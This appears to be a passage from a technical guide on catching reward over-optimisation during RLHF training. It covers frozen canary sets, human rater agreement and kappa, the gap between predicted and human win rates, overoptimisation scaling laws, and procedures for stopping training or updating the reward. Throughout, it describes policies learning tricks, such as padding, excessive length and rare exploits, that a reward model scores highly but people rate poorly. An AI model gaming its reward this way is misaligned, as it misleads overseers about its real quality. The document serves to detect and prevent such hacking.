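Probe pairs can also test any judge that developers use alongside human raters. *When Rubrics Fail* (2026) took a similar approach, using one model to insert errors into another model's medical answers and three model graders to apply HealthBench's criteria to both versions. For every grader, the most common result was a tie. Graders using a checklist can penalise only what its items mention, so an unexpected error often leaves the score unchanged. The same would be true of a new reward hack, which is a good reason to ask raters for an overall preference as well.

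### Choices or scores

To measure that preference, developers can ask people to choose between two answers or to score each one. A choice can also record how strong the preference is. Lambert describes a five-point scale from "A much better" through a tie to "B much better", and an eight-point scale without a tie. Choices against a stored reference also directly give the win rate needed for the reward-human gap.

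Scores vary considerably even between experienced graders. In *Frontier AI performance across the business disciplines* (2026), three people who had graded at business schools often gave the same answer different partial credit, though each had written a separate marking scheme, which must explain some of the spread. Whether people score answers separately or compare them directly may also change what they notice. For some pairs of answers in *Peering Through Preferences* (2023), one group's separate scores favoured one answer and another group's direct choices favoured the other. People who saw the answers side by side remarked on differences, such as one being "a bit unnatural" next to the other.

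Several recent studies comparing separate scores with direct comparisons used models as judges, so they are only indirect evidence about people. In *Diagnosing and Repairing Persona Collapse in LLM Advice* (2026), two model judges agreed on which of two pieces of advice was better 75% of the time when the researchers inferred this from separate scores, and 88% when the judges compared each piece directly with a human-written reference, in both orders. The direct comparisons also matched the majority of human rankings more often (73% against 63–69%). *WebDevJudge* (2025) also found comparisons more reliable, and found that yes-or-no questions worked better than a multi-point scale for judging single answers. *Evaluating LLMs as Judges of Counterspeech Quality Against Online Hate Speech* (2026), however, found no significant difference between the formats. Overall, these studies favour comparisons,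 but not by enough to rule out scores where they suit the task better.

Stiennon and colleagues used seven-point scales because their policies' news summaries were about half as long as those from a model trained on news, which made side-by-side choices hard to interpret. They tied points on the scale to concrete faults. For example, a summary with any unsupported statement could get at most 5 for accuracy. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (Camuffo, Gambardella and colleagues, 2026) traces this technique to the behaviourally anchored rating scales of the 1960s, which define each point by an example.

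Raters should record how strongly they prefer an answer, because weak preferences are less stable. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) had ten participants judge the same pairs again after three days, without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same answer 73.9% of the time if they had first called it much better, and 58.6% if they had called it slightly better. The paper then tested its models only on the "much better" pairs. This makes the test cleaner but easier, and many pairs late in a run will be close. A canary set should keep both kinds of pair and show results for each.

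### How far raters agree

The simplest measure of agreement is the share of items on which two raters give the same verdict. That percentage is hard to interpret without knowing how ties were treated. *MindTailor* (2026) cites an earlier study in which people agreed with each other about 63% of the time with ties included and 81% without them.

Some agreement is also luck, especially when one verdict is much more common than the other. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

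$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1-p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected if each rater gave out the same proportion of each verdict at random. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. In Hisada and colleagues' study, two physicians independently judged whether chatbot answers met each marking criterion, and they agreed on 75.6% of items. The final verdicts were split almost evenly, so chance alone would give about 50%, and kappa was 0.51. Now suppose two raters each approve 90% of answers and agree on 85% of them (invented numbers). Chance would give 82%, so kappa is only 0.17 despite the higher raw figure. *From Feelings to Metrics* (2026) gives the same warning about unbalanced verdicts. Both numbers belong in the records. (Fleiss's kappa extends the idea to more than two raters, and Krippendorff's alpha also handles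 missing ratings and ordered scales.)

Disagreement between raters limits how well any reward model can appear to do. On news summaries, Stiennon and colleagues' larger reward model agreed with labellers 66.5% of the time, almost as often as the labellers agreed with each other (66.9%).

A perfect reward model could agree with people more often than the 66.9% rate at which they agree with each other. Suppose a share $q$ of people prefer the more popular answer in a pair. Two randomly chosen people then agree with probability $q^2+(1-q)^2$. A perfect reward model, which always picks the more popular answer, agrees with a random person with probability $q$, which is at least as high. If every pair were equally contested, 66.9% agreement between people would mean $q = 0.79$, and a perfect reward model would score 79%. At the other extreme, if people were unanimous on 34% of pairs and evenly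 split on the rest, it would score 66.9%. On this calculation, the actual reward model was somewhere between nearly perfect and 12 points short of perfect.

Only repeated ratings of the same pairs can narrow that range, which is the main reason to have several people rate each stored pair. Majority verdicts are also more reliable than individual ones. When Stiennon and colleagues took the most common verdict of three labellers, agreement with the researchers rose from 72% to 77%. They still usually collected one label per comparison, because they wanted as many comparisons as possible for training. The stored half of a canary set is much smaller than a training set and needs rating only once, so three or more raters per pair are affordable. Developers should keep the individual verdicts as well as the majority. *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (2026) points out that disagreement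 between people need not be noise, and that an even split on a pair may correctly describe public opinion.

Another way to reduce noise is adjudication, in which further experts settle the disagreements. Hisada and colleagues did this for 997 judgments. Against the settled verdicts, their best automatic grader scored 0.851 and the two physicians scored 0.858 and 0.898, though the physicians had some advantage because their own judgments had gone into the verdicts. On the same measure, the physicians had scored 0.756 against each other, but that figure is not comparable with the grader's score because it was not measured against the settled verdicts.

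### Experts or crowdworkers

Careful training can bring hired labellers' judgments close to those of the researchers. Stiennon and colleagues gave their labellers paid practice with feedback, kept those who worked fast enough and agreed with the researchers often enough, and answered questions in a shared chat room. On one group of comparisons, the labellers agreed with the researchers 77% of the time, and the researchers agreed with each other 73% of the time. After discussing a comparison, the researchers agreed about 95% of the time. Much of their original disagreement therefore came from oversights or unclear standards, unless the discussion made people conform.

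Labellers without the relevant knowledge cannot judge whether a legal or medical answer is right, and a confident mistake may well impress them. Specialists can judge these answers, but they are expensive. In *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), professionals compared AI-produced and human-produced work from their own occupations, taking over an hour per comparison on average. With nine comparisons on each of 220 tasks, rating one model took roughly 2,000 hours. Asking specialists narrower questions costs far less. *LexRubric* (2026) reports paying legal experts about $1.50 per answer to apply a prepared list of criteria.

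Expert raters don't always agree. The professionals in *GDPval* agreed 70.8% of the time, on a measure that gives half credit when one rater declares a tie and the other does not. In other expert-rated sets, mostly built to check automatic graders, agreement ranged from moderate to almost perfect. *PRBench* (2025) had two experts mark answers to 101 professional tasks. *DRBench Pro* (2026) used ten annotators with PhD-level training, who worked without seeing each other's verdicts. A third person settled any disagreement. *MKA* (2026) limited its criteria to objective checks, such as whether a computed value is within a stated tolerance.

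| Expert-rated set | Question put to raters | Agreement between raters |
|---|---|---|
| Patwardhan and colleagues | Which piece of work is better? | 70.8%, with half credit for some ties |
| Hisada and colleagues | Does the health answer meet this criterion? | 75.6%; kappa 0.51 |
| *PRBench* | Does the professional answer meet this criterion? | Kappa 0.59 |
| *DRBench Pro* | Does the report contain this knowledge: fully, partly or not at all? | Kappa 0.84 |
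| *MKA* | Does the work pass this factual check? | 99.8%; kappa above 0.99 |

The figures in the table are not strictly comparable, but agreement seems to depend at least as much on the question as on the raters' qualifications. Choosing questions for high agreement alone would be a mistake, because a policy can pass every factual check and still pad its answers or flatter the user. In *Agreement Without Alignment* (2026), clearer marking instructions made model judges agree more with one another but no more with people. It makes sense for trained crowdworkers to give overall preferences on everyday prompts and for specialists to judge the prompts that need their knowledge, with a few factual questions added for the suspected hacks. *Thomson* (2026) recommends drafting the instructions, revising them by hand and testing them for ambiguities before any expert starts work, because expert time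 is too expensive to spend on finding the flaws.

The closest published counterpart to the stored answers in a canary set is probably the file that HealthBench provides for testing graders. According to *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026), it contains 29,511 model answers with 60,896 physician grades on 34 shared criteria, or about two grades per answer. Anyone can run a new grader on the same answers and compare its grades with the physicians'. Sets like this still leave a gap for training. *PRBench* and *JHealthBench-L*, for example, took their answers from commercial models, so they test a grader on ordinary answers rather than on those of a policy trained to score well with that grader.

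### How rare a hack the set can catch

Suppose a policy learns a trick that it uses on 0.5% of training prompts, and the canary set has 400 random prompts. Each prompt has a 99.5% chance of not setting off the trick, so the chance that none of them does is

$$0.995^{400} \approx 0.13$$

So the set would contain no example in about one run in eight. If raters find no hacks in 400 answers, the true rate could still be as high as about 0.75%, because at that rate they would find none 5% of the time. This upper limit is approximately 3 divided by the number of prompts. In a service with a million conversations a day, 0.75% is 7,500 conversations a day.

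Developers need 598 random prompts for a 95% chance of including at least one example of a hack that occurs on 0.5% of prompts. For a hack that occurs on 0.1%, they need 2,995. These figures assume that raters always recognise the hack. If raters miss it half the time, the chance of finding no examples of the 0.5% hack in 400 prompts rises from 13% to 37%.

Even when the set contains examples of a hack, they will hardly change the win rate. A hack that occurs in 0.5% of answers should appear about twice in 400, and two extra losses lower the win rate by half a point. Somebody has to notice the strange answers individually, so raters should have a box for comments, and somebody should read the comments. The professionals in Patwardhan and colleagues' study explained each choice in writing, which allowed the researchers to sort the reasons for losing into groups such as ignored instructions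 and poor formatting.

Sampling several answers to each prompt helps detect only some hacks. If the policy uses a hack at random on any prompt, three answers to each of 400 prompts are as likely to catch it as one answer to each of 1,200 prompts. If only certain prompts trigger the hack, extra answers to the other prompts don't help detect it.

For the same reason, more prompts usually do more for coverage than more raters. With 1,200 ratings to spend, developers could have three people rate answers to 400 prompts, leaving a 13% chance of missing the 0.5% hack entirely, or one person rate answers to 1,200 prompts, which reduces it to 0.2%. The organisers of a 2024 evaluation of AI-written answers with citations faced a similar choice. As *Support Evaluation for the TREC 2024 RAG Track* (2025) explains, they had judges check only the first citation in each sentence so that the budget would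 cover more topics. The opposite can hold where opinions really differ. In *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (2026), allowing for each rater's habits across items increased the best number of raters per item, from 9 to 20 on a set of toxicity judgments. A compromise is one rater for most fresh answers and several for a random subset. (How many ratings it takes to detect a change in the win rate is a separate calculation, which belongs with setting the alarm.)

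Targeted prompts are much more efficient than random ones for detecting hacks that somebody has thought of. If a trick appears on one in ten prompts of a particular kind, 50 such prompts will miss it only 0.5% of the time. The set also needs a large random sample of prompts to detect hacks nobody anticipated.

### Records and separation from training data

A frozen set is useful only if developers can show that it hasn't changed. Each release should have a version number and a cryptographic hash, a short code computed from the files that changes if anyone alters a single character. The hash should cover the rating instructions as well as the prompts, answers and individual ratings, because new wording can change how people rate. Hisada and colleagues published hashes of their grading instructions after moving two blocks of text, and kept the physicians' reasons for every revision. They also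 recorded the sampling settings of each model they tested. Developers need to record these settings for fresh answers too, since a change in the system prompt or temperature (which controls randomness) can look like an effect of training.

The people building the set should write down the rules for using the ratings before seeing any results. Hisada and colleagues decided in advance how they would choose an automatic grader, including how much worse than the best candidate an acceptable grader could be. *Agreement Without Alignment* describes a stricter procedure, in which the researchers sealed a record of the final set-up before they extracted the human labels for their test items.

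Keeping the set out of training requires checking it against the training data for every model involved: the policy's example answers and reinforcement learning prompts, the reward model's comparisons, and any second scorer's training data. Searching for exact copies isn't enough, because a reworded prompt or another question about the same document can also leak test content. *Agreement Without Alignment* split its data by whole articles and conversations, so that no source text appeared in both parts.

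When a search finds near-duplicates between the canary set and the training data, deleting the training copy is better than deleting the canary prompt. Common requests, such as help with a cover letter, have the most near-duplicates, so deleting them from the canary set would leave unusual prompts that no longer resemble the training data.

Publishing the set makes it harder to keep separate from training. *Health-SCORE* (2026) condensed HealthBench's published criteria into 29 general ones to use as training rewards. This is a legitimate use of public data, but a developer who trains on those rewards can no longer treat HealthBench as an independent check. A private set also becomes less independent if developers use it for routine choices. Stiennon and colleagues trained between 3 and 10 versions of each reward model from different random starting points and kept the one that did best on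 part of their validation data. Such choices are necessary, but each one slightly inflates later scores on the data used to make it. Developers should therefore use other data for routine selection, limit access to the canary set to a few people, and log who consults it, when and for what decision.

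## Rating fresh answers as training proceeds

Training can begin once the set is frozen. At each chosen checkpoint, people compare the policy's fresh answers with the stored references, and developers check the resulting win rate against the one the reward model predicts.

### The steps of a check

The checkpoint answers each prompt under the sampling settings recorded with the set. Raters see the fresh answer and the reference side by side, in random order. Nothing they see identifies the fresh answer or shows how far the run has gone, because people who know an answer comes from late in training may expect it to be better. If the timetable allows, developers can hold back the answers from two or three checkpoints and mix them in one batch, so that any lapse in the raters' care affects all the checkpoints equally.

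Often there won't be time for that, and the raters' standards may shift between batches. Stiennon and colleagues guarded against this "labeler drift" by including one kind of comparison in most batches. It paired human reference summaries with summaries from their supervised baseline, a model trained to imitate human-written summaries. Labellers preferred one to the other at a roughly constant rate. A canary set already contains answers from the starting model, so developers can include some of these in every batch. With a hundred such pairs, developers will detect only a large shift, since chance alone can easily move the win rate by ten points.

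Comparing each checkpoint with a fixed reference is also fairly easy for raters. In Stiennon and colleagues' project, labellers and researchers agreed most often, about 85% of the time, when skilled labellers compared a baseline summary with a reference. Agreement fell to about 65% when the least skilled labellers compared two summaries from a single policy trained by reinforcement learning. Answers from two neighbouring checkpoints would probably be nearly as hard to tell apart.

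The drawback is that a reference can become too easy to beat. If the policy and the reference are equally good, an improvement worth half a point of reward raises the win rate from 50% to 62%. If the policy already wins 95% of the time, the same improvement raises it only to 97%, a change that 400 ratings could hardly detect. Developers who expect large gains should store a second, stronger reference from the start. They can also compare checkpoints directly. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) compared the starting policy with checkpoints from steps 79 and 158 and turned the results into ratings on a common scale. It used GPT-4o as the judge on the grounds that human evaluation was too expensive and too slow to guide a run.

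To get the predicted win rate, developers score both answers to each prompt, convert the difference into a probability with the Bradley-Terry formula, and average over the $n$ prompts:

$$\hat{W} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{1}{1+e^{-(r(x_i,\,y_i)-r(x_i,\,y_i^{\text{ref}}))}}$$

Here $y_i$ is the fresh answer and $y_i^{\text{ref}}$ the reference. Each score difference has to be converted to a probability before averaging, because averaging the differences first gives a different result. Suppose the policy leads by 4 points on one prompt and trails by 2 on another (invented numbers). The average lead is 1 point, which converts to 73%, while the two separate probabilities are 98% and 12% and average 55%. Averaging first would therefore create a spurious gap of 18 percentage points.

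The reward-human gap is $\hat{W}$ minus the human win rate, with ties counted as half a win. Developers plot both win rates against the KL divergence because step counts aren't comparable between runs with different learning rates. According to Lambert, researchers already track this divergence closely, since a very large value can indicate a bug or a broken model.

The square root of the divergence is often a better axis. Bai and colleagues found that reward rose roughly linearly with it for much of training. Their explanation is that near the starting model, the divergence grows with the square of the change in the policy, while the reward grows in proportion to the change. It is easy to see on such a graph if the curve of human ratings bends away from the reward curve, especially if developers convert the human win rates into score differences.

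### A worked example

In a hypothetical run, each of 400 canary prompts has one reference answer, and one person rates each fresh answer. To keep the arithmetic simple, we assume the reward model scores the policy's answer above the reference by the same margin on every prompt. The first check uses the starting model, so the policy's divergence from that model is zero.

| Check | KL (nats) | Policy's lead in reward | Predicted win rate | Human win rate | Reward-human gap | Lead implied by human win rate |
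|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.2 | 55% | 55% | 0 points | 0.20 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.6 | 65% | 62% | 3 points | 0.49 |
| 3 | 5 | 1.1 | 75% | 60% | 15 points | 0.41 |
| 4 | 16 | 1.8 | 86% | 47% | 39 points | −0.12 |

By the fourth check the problem is obvious, because people prefer the starting model's answers to the policy's. It is harder to see at the third check, where the human win rate has slipped from 62% to 60%, or from 248 wins to 240. With 400 ratings per check, each figure is uncertain by about five points either way, so the drop is too small to show whether the answers have got worse. A developer who looked only at the human win rate might even be pleased, because 60% is still above the 55% at the start.

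The gap between predicted and actual wins is much clearer. The reward model predicted 300 wins and people awarded 240, a shortfall far too large to be explained by chance in 400 ratings. The prediction adds no rater noise, which is part of why the gap can stand out before the human curve visibly turns down. The next section covers significance tests and the extra false alarms from repeated checks.

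The last column shows how much of the reward gain human raters confirmed. Between the first and second checks, the policy gained 0.4 points of reward and about 0.29 points by human judgement, so raters confirmed roughly 70% of the gain. Between the second and third, it gained another 0.5 points of reward, but raters saw no improvement. By the third check, the reward has probably stopped measuring progress. That is a good reason to examine the answers closely, but it does not yet prove that quality has fallen.

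### Gaps without reward hacking

Ordinary miscalibration also produces a gap. A reward model is well calibrated if people choose its favoured answer 75% of the time when it predicts 75%. Bai and colleagues found that their reward models were very well calibrated when trained only on helpfulness data, but slightly underconfident when trained on a mixture of helpfulness and harmlessness data, meaning that people chose the favoured answer more often than predicted. Underconfidence makes the gap negative early in a run and can hide the first signs of hacking.

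Developers should therefore compare each gap with its value at the start. The reward model may undervalue the reference answers, perhaps because people wrote them and the model learned only from machine-written text. If so, it will overrate the policy's chances from the first check. A gap that grows from 6 points at the start to 7 later would be no cause for alarm.

Subtracting the starting gap does not correct every kind of miscalibration. In another invented case, the reward model has the right preferences but overstates every lead by half. At the first check in the table, a claimed lead of 0.2 would really be 0.13, and the gap would be under 2 points, too small to distinguish from zero with 400 ratings. At the third check, a claimed lead of 1.1 would really be 0.73. People would choose the policy 67.5% of the time, so the gap would be 7.5 points even without hacking. This kind of miscalibration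 could therefore account for half of the 15-point gap in the example.

Before the run, developers can use the stored pairs to calibrate the reward model. They divide its score differences by a single number, chosen so that its predicted win rates best fit the human ratings, and use the same number at every later check. This correction is least certain for large score differences, because few stored pairs have them. Bai and colleagues found their reward models less well calibrated at high scores, so the gap between predicted and human-rated win rates will probably widen somewhat late in a run even after the correction.

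If crowdworkers supplied the reward model's training data and specialists rate the canary answers, the gap at the start may simply reflect disagreement between the two groups. It may also change as the policy's answers improve in ways that only specialists notice.

Developers should record the average length of the answers beside the two win rates, because longer answers may explain part of a rise in both. Stiennon and colleagues' policies learned to write longer summaries. When the researchers controlled for length, people preferred the policies' summaries to the references about five percentage points less often, though they still preferred the larger policy's summaries about 65% of the time.

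### What people said about trained policies

Stiennon and colleagues ran the best-known experiment of this kind with human raters. They trained several summarisation policies against the same reward model, an earlier version with 1.3 billion parameters, and varied the KL penalty so that some policies moved much further from the starting model than others. Labellers then compared each policy's summaries with the human-written references.

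Lightly optimised policies wrote better summaries than the starting model. With further optimisation, the human win rate fell below the reward model's prediction. Eventually the reward model was anti-correlated with the labellers' preferences, so policies with higher predicted win rates tended to have lower real ones.

Halving the penalty coefficient from 0.10 to 0.05 multiplied a policy's final distance from the starting model by five. Policies trained on this reward model ended 3.8 nats away with a coefficient of 0.10, 9.4 nats away with 0.07, and 19 nats away with 0.05. The experiment also included a policy at 250 nats. The final policies that the team recommended, which were trained on later reward models, were 14 and 18 nats away.

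These were separately trained policies, each rated once, rather than checkpoints from a single run. The experiment shows that human ratings can rise and then fall while the reward model's prediction keeps rising, but not how soon developers would have noticed the fall if they had been monitoring a single run.

The team saw a similar pattern with ROUGE, a word-overlap measure, and no reinforcement learning. They used best-of-N sampling, picking summaries with either a reward model or ROUGE. According to human raters, quality peaked sooner and at a much lower level with ROUGE. How far a reward can be optimised before quality falls therefore depends partly on the reward, and a KL limit that was safe with one reward model may be far too loose for another.

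Bai and colleagues rated checkpoints from actual training runs. The researchers converted crowdworkers' choices between the models' replies into Elo ratings, a system from chess in which a lead of 400 points means odds of ten to one. A lead of one point from the reward model is equivalent to about 174 Elo points, so they could plot predictions and results on the same scale. (In the invented run, the reward model would predict a rise of 278 Elo points between the first check and the fourth, and the human ratings would show a fall of 56.)

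The crowdworkers' ratings improved considerably during training, but fell short of the reward model's predictions. Bai and colleagues attribute a significant part of the shortfall to the policy moving towards answers unlike those the reward model was trained on. They also tried a cheaper check that used reward models trained on separate halves of their data.

The crowdworkers wrote their own prompts, so this was not a canary set either. People may ask a better model harder questions, and Bai and colleagues acknowledge that their pool of crowdworkers changed during the project and probably improved. Either change could affect the size of the gap. Fixed prompts rule out changes in the questions, and rating stored answers again helps account for changes in the raters. The two studies still agree on the main point despite using different tasks, raters and ways of collecting choices, so the gap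 is unlikely to be an accident of one design.

### Where the true reward peaks

Human ratings are too expensive for mapping these curves in detail. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) replaced people with a "gold" reward model of 6 billion parameters, so none of the results below comes from human raters. They trained smaller reward models, of 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on the gold model's choices, then optimised policies against these smaller models and recorded the gold score throughout.

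They tested best-of-N sampling and reinforcement learning with PPO. With $d = \sqrt{\mathrm{KL}}$ as the distance from the starting model, and the starting gold score set to zero, the gold scores fitted these formulas:

$$R_{\text{best-of-N}}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta d) \qquad\qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

The constants $\alpha$ and $\beta$ differ between the two methods and between reward models. Roughly, $\alpha$ describes the early gains and $\beta$ describes how quickly over-optimisation reduces them. Larger reward models had smaller values of $\beta$. The researchers point out that the formula for reinforcement learning can't be right very close to the start, where it gives an infinitely steep rise.

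Setting the slope of each curve to zero gives the position of the peak. For best-of-N sampling the slope is $\alpha - 2\beta d$, so

$$d^* = \frac{\alpha}{2\beta}, \qquad \mathrm{KL}^* = \frac{\alpha^2}{4\beta^2}, \qquad R^* = \frac{\alpha^2}{4\beta}$$

(A caption in the paper gives $\alpha/2\beta$ as the maximum score, but it is the distance at which the maximum occurs.) For reinforcement learning the slope is $\alpha - \beta\log d - \beta$, so

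$$d^* = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}, \qquad \mathrm{KL}^* = e^{2(\alpha/\beta - 1)}, \qquad R^* = \beta e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$$

The exponential makes the peak in reinforcement learning very hard to predict. With invented values of $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.5$, the gold score peaks at about 7 nats. If $\beta$ is 0.4 instead, it peaks at about 20. A developer would need to know both constants precisely to set a safe limit before the run, but would need ratings from well into a run to estimate them.

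The formulas also help developers decide when to check. In the reinforcement learning formula, a policy at $s$ times the best distance keeps a fraction $s(1-\log s)$ of its peak gain. Suppose developers check each time $d$ grows by half, so the KL divergence grows by a factor of 2.25 between checks. Five checks at 2, 4.5, 10, 23 and 51 nats would cover most runs of the kind described here. If the true peak falls exactly on one check, the policy will have lost 11% of its peak gain by the next check and 57% by the one after.

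If training had raised the human win rate from 55% to 65%, losing 11% of that improvement would lower the win rate by about one point, too little to detect. Developers who wait for the human win rate to fall may therefore need two checks after the peak to see the decline, and by then more than half of the improvement is gone. They can still return to an earlier checkpoint if they saved one.

The gap should already be wide by then. In the formula for best-of-N sampling, the gold score at its peak is exactly half of what it would have been if the early gains had continued in a straight line. The small reward model's own score kept rising in a roughly straight line, although Gao and colleagues could not fit it well. By this rough calculation, the reward model's score has risen at least twice as much as the gold score when the gold score peaks.

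However, a widening gap between the score and the true reward doesn't always mean that the true reward will peak and then fall. Gao and colleagues consider a case where the score is the true reward plus independent random noise, both normally distributed. Choosing high-scoring answers then selects partly for true reward and partly for noise that happens to be high. If the two vary equally, only half of any gain in score is real. The gap grows for as long as training continues, but the true reward never falls.

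Because their gold scores did fall, they conclude that something besides noise was responsible, most likely the reward model failing on unfamiliar answers. Noise alone would be a reason to discount the reward, while failure on unfamiliar answers would be a reason to stop training. The gap does not show which one is responsible, so developers also have to plot the human win rate.

The best-of-N formula passed an unusually fair test. Gao and colleagues chose it after seeing results only for up to 1,000 samples per prompt (about 6 nats), and it then predicted the scores for up to 60,000 samples (about 10 nats). Their test of the reinforcement learning formula was weaker. They fitted it to the early part of each curve and extended it, but they had already seen the later part when they chose the formula. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023), which describes the same set-up,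 also treats over-optimisation as a persistent problem.

Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning used far more KL divergence than best-of-N sampling to reach the same point on the curve, so a limit learned from a low-compute sampling experiment would be wrong for a training run. But their 1.2-billion and 6-billion-parameter policies peaked at almost the same divergence against the same reward model. A pilot run with a small policy might therefore be informative about a larger one, though this comparison covers only two sizes, both small by current standards.

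Gao and colleagues also found that a KL penalty acted like early stopping: it limited how far the policy moved from its starting point, but the gold score at any given distance was the same with or without it. If this holds in general, it makes Stiennon and colleagues' separately trained policies more comparable to checkpoints from one run. Lambert, however, writes that a higher penalty does reduce over-optimisation at a given distance, but requires more training steps. Gao and colleagues warn that their finding may depend heavily on the training settings, so developers should not assume that curves from runs with different penalties will coincide.

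A check needs hundreds of prompts because only the average over many prompts follows the smooth curves. One riddle from the paper, "What is full of holes but still holds water?", shows how much the gold score can vary on a single prompt. The best of 10 answers, according to a small reward model, was "A sponge", with a gold score of 0.48. The best of 100 was about a tornado and had a higher reward but a gold score of −0.34. The best of 30,000 was about a pothole, and the gold score recovered to 0.55.

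The riddle also shows the weakness of the whole approach, because the gold model scored the pothole above the sponge and most people would surely disagree. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their experiments leave out any mismatch between the labels and what people want, and that reward models may resemble one another more than they resemble people. The shape of the curves is good evidence for how to space the checks, but not for where, in nats, a real run will peak.

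### Stopping and updating the reward

Developers can also use the ratings from a check to repair the reward. Gao and colleagues calculated that retraining the reward model $k$ times, at equal distances along the way, would raise the final gold score by $\beta d \log k$ if $\alpha$ and $\beta$ stayed the same each time. They did not test that assumption.

Ye and Benton (2026), in *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*, tried something similar on two tasks. They trained Qwen3-8B, a small open model, to write short stories, and Claude Haiku 4.5 to write plans for experiments in AI alignment research. The reward came from a copy of the model in training, prompted to grade answers. Claude Opus 4.1 and Opus 4.5 acted as the experts, writing a critique of each answer and scoring it out of 100. Because the experts were models, the study shows how well a procedure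 can track a stronger model's judgments.

Their main procedure with grading prompts runs as follows:

1. Collect fresh answers from the current policy and have the expert grade them.
2. Write several candidate grading prompts based on the expert's critiques, and keep the three whose scores agree best with the expert's.
3. Train the policy for 50 steps on the average score from those prompts.
4. Have the expert grade 100 new answers.
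5. If the expert's average score has fallen by less than one standard deviation since the last check, train for another 50 steps. Otherwise, return to the first step and update the grading prompts.

The fourth step includes a check because Ye and Benton found over-optimisation difficult to reverse. In their runs it typically set in within a few hundred training steps, but when it began varied considerably between runs that differed only in their random seed, so a developer can't find a safe number of training steps once and reuse it.

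Two features of the procedure would need to change for a canary set. The researchers picked the answers to check at random, so some of the change between checks may come from easier or harder prompts. They also added the checked answers to the pool they used for later updates, so the checks were no longer independent, much as in Ziegler and colleagues' work. The stopping rule could also miss a gradual decline, because it compares each check only with the previous one and each drop could stay just under the threshold. Comparing each check with the best one so far would avoid that.

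Ye and Benton first trained policies directly on the expert's scores. This took up to about 100,000 graded answers and raised the score by 39 points for stories and 18 points for research plans. They report their other results as a share of that improvement.

| Method | Stories (Qwen3-8B) | Research plans (Haiku 4.5) |
|---|---|---|
| Original grading prompt, stopped when the expert's score fell | 8% | 39% |
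| Grading prompts updated after checks | Up to 35%, with 50 times fewer expert grades | About 35%, with 30 times fewer |
| Reward model fine-tuned on the expert's critiques | About 80%, with up to 20 times fewer; 100%, with 3 times fewer | 100%, with 10 times fewer |

The first row shows the closest case to using a canary set purely as an alarm. Stopping at the right time kept the policy from getting worse, but for stories it achieved only a twelfth of the possible improvement, because the reward stopped giving useful guidance so early. An alarm can help developers keep a good checkpoint, but they need a better reward to improve on it.

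Updating the grading prompts helped with stories, though almost all of the gain came from the first update. Later prompts usually agreed with the expert less than the original ones had at the start of the run. For research plans, updated prompts did no better than the original. Gao and colleagues assume that every retrained reward is as good as the first, which evidently isn't true here.

Fine-tuning worked much better, but the experiments provide little evidence about checking, because the researchers updated the reward at fixed intervals of 250 to 800 steps without waiting for a check to show a fall. The critiques were important, because when the researchers trained a reward model on the expert's scores alone, over-optimisation began within 200 steps after every update. Checking that run every 500 steps would have been too late each time.

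Ye and Benton ran each method only once or twice because of the cost. The differences between fine-tuning and grading prompts are large enough to trust even with so few runs, but the four-point difference between 35% and 39% may be due to chance.

### Advantage correlation

Ye and Benton also wanted to know, before training on a reward, whether it would remain useful. They chose a measure called advantage correlation, which requires several answers to each prompt. An answer's advantage is its score minus the average score of the answers to the same prompt.

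If each small training step changes the probability of an answer in proportion to its advantage under the training reward, then the expected change in the expert's score is

$$\Delta J_{\text{exp}} \approx \eta\,\mathbb{E}\left[R_{\text{exp}}\,A_{\text{pr}}\right]$$

where $\eta$ is the step size, $R_{\text{exp}}$ the expert's score and $A_{\text{pr}}$ the advantage under the training reward. The change is positive when the answers that training encourages are, on average, the ones the expert likes. To compare rewards with different scales, Ye and Benton divide by the standard deviations for each prompt and average over prompts:

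$$\rho = \mathbb{E}_{x}\left[\frac{\mathbb{E}_{y}\left[A_{\text{exp}}A_{\text{pr}}\mid x\right]}{\sigma\left[A_{\text{exp}}\mid x\right]\,\sigma\left[A_{\text{pr}}\mid x\right]}\right]$$

Suppose a reward model scores four answers to one prompt at 5, 6, 7 and 8, and the expert scores them at 40, 60, 50 and 70. The two rankings differ only in the order of the middle two answers. Subtracting each one's mean score gives advantages of −1.5, −0.5, 0.5 and 1.5 for the reward model and −15, 5, −5 and 15 for the expert, with a correlation of 0.8.

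If the reward model added 3 points to all four scores, the correlation would still be 0.8, but the predicted win rate against a reference answer would rise sharply. Advantage correlation measures whether the reward still scores the policy's better answers above its worse ones, while the reward-human gap measures whether it scores them all too high, so a reward can fail one test and pass the other. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) describes a similar pair of measurements, with a gold reward model instead of people. Every 50 steps, the researchers recorded how often the training reward and the gold model ranked pairs of the policy's current answers the same way. They also reported the policy's win rate against reference answers.

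In Ye and Benton's experiments, advantage correlation fell during training, and it tended to fall faster for rewards that were easier to over-optimise. The correlation was also a reasonable guide for choosing between rewards made in the same way. For stories, the grading prompts that had a higher correlation at the start usually led to better policies.

The correlation was unreliable as an alarm. In later rounds of the story-writing run with updated grading prompts, it was sometimes positive while the expert's score was falling. A more direct estimate, calculated from the actual training updates, was also too optimistic. It almost always predicted improvement during periods of decline, and when it did predict a fall, around step 560 of one run, the real fall was much larger.

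Ye and Benton suggest that stories improve gradually, but that incoherence, invented facts or excessive length can ruin them suddenly. In one run, the expert's score collapsed around step 700 as the answers became extremely long and switched between languages.

Rare exploits may explain part of this. Suppose one answer in 1,000 uses a trick that the reward model scores highly but people rate poorly, and training doubles its frequency every 10 steps (invented numbers). A sample of 800 answers would contain about one example, which would barely affect the correlation. After 50 steps the trick would appear in 3% of answers, and after 80 steps in about a quarter. The correlation would have been accurate when the developers measured it, but the policy's answers would soon have changed.

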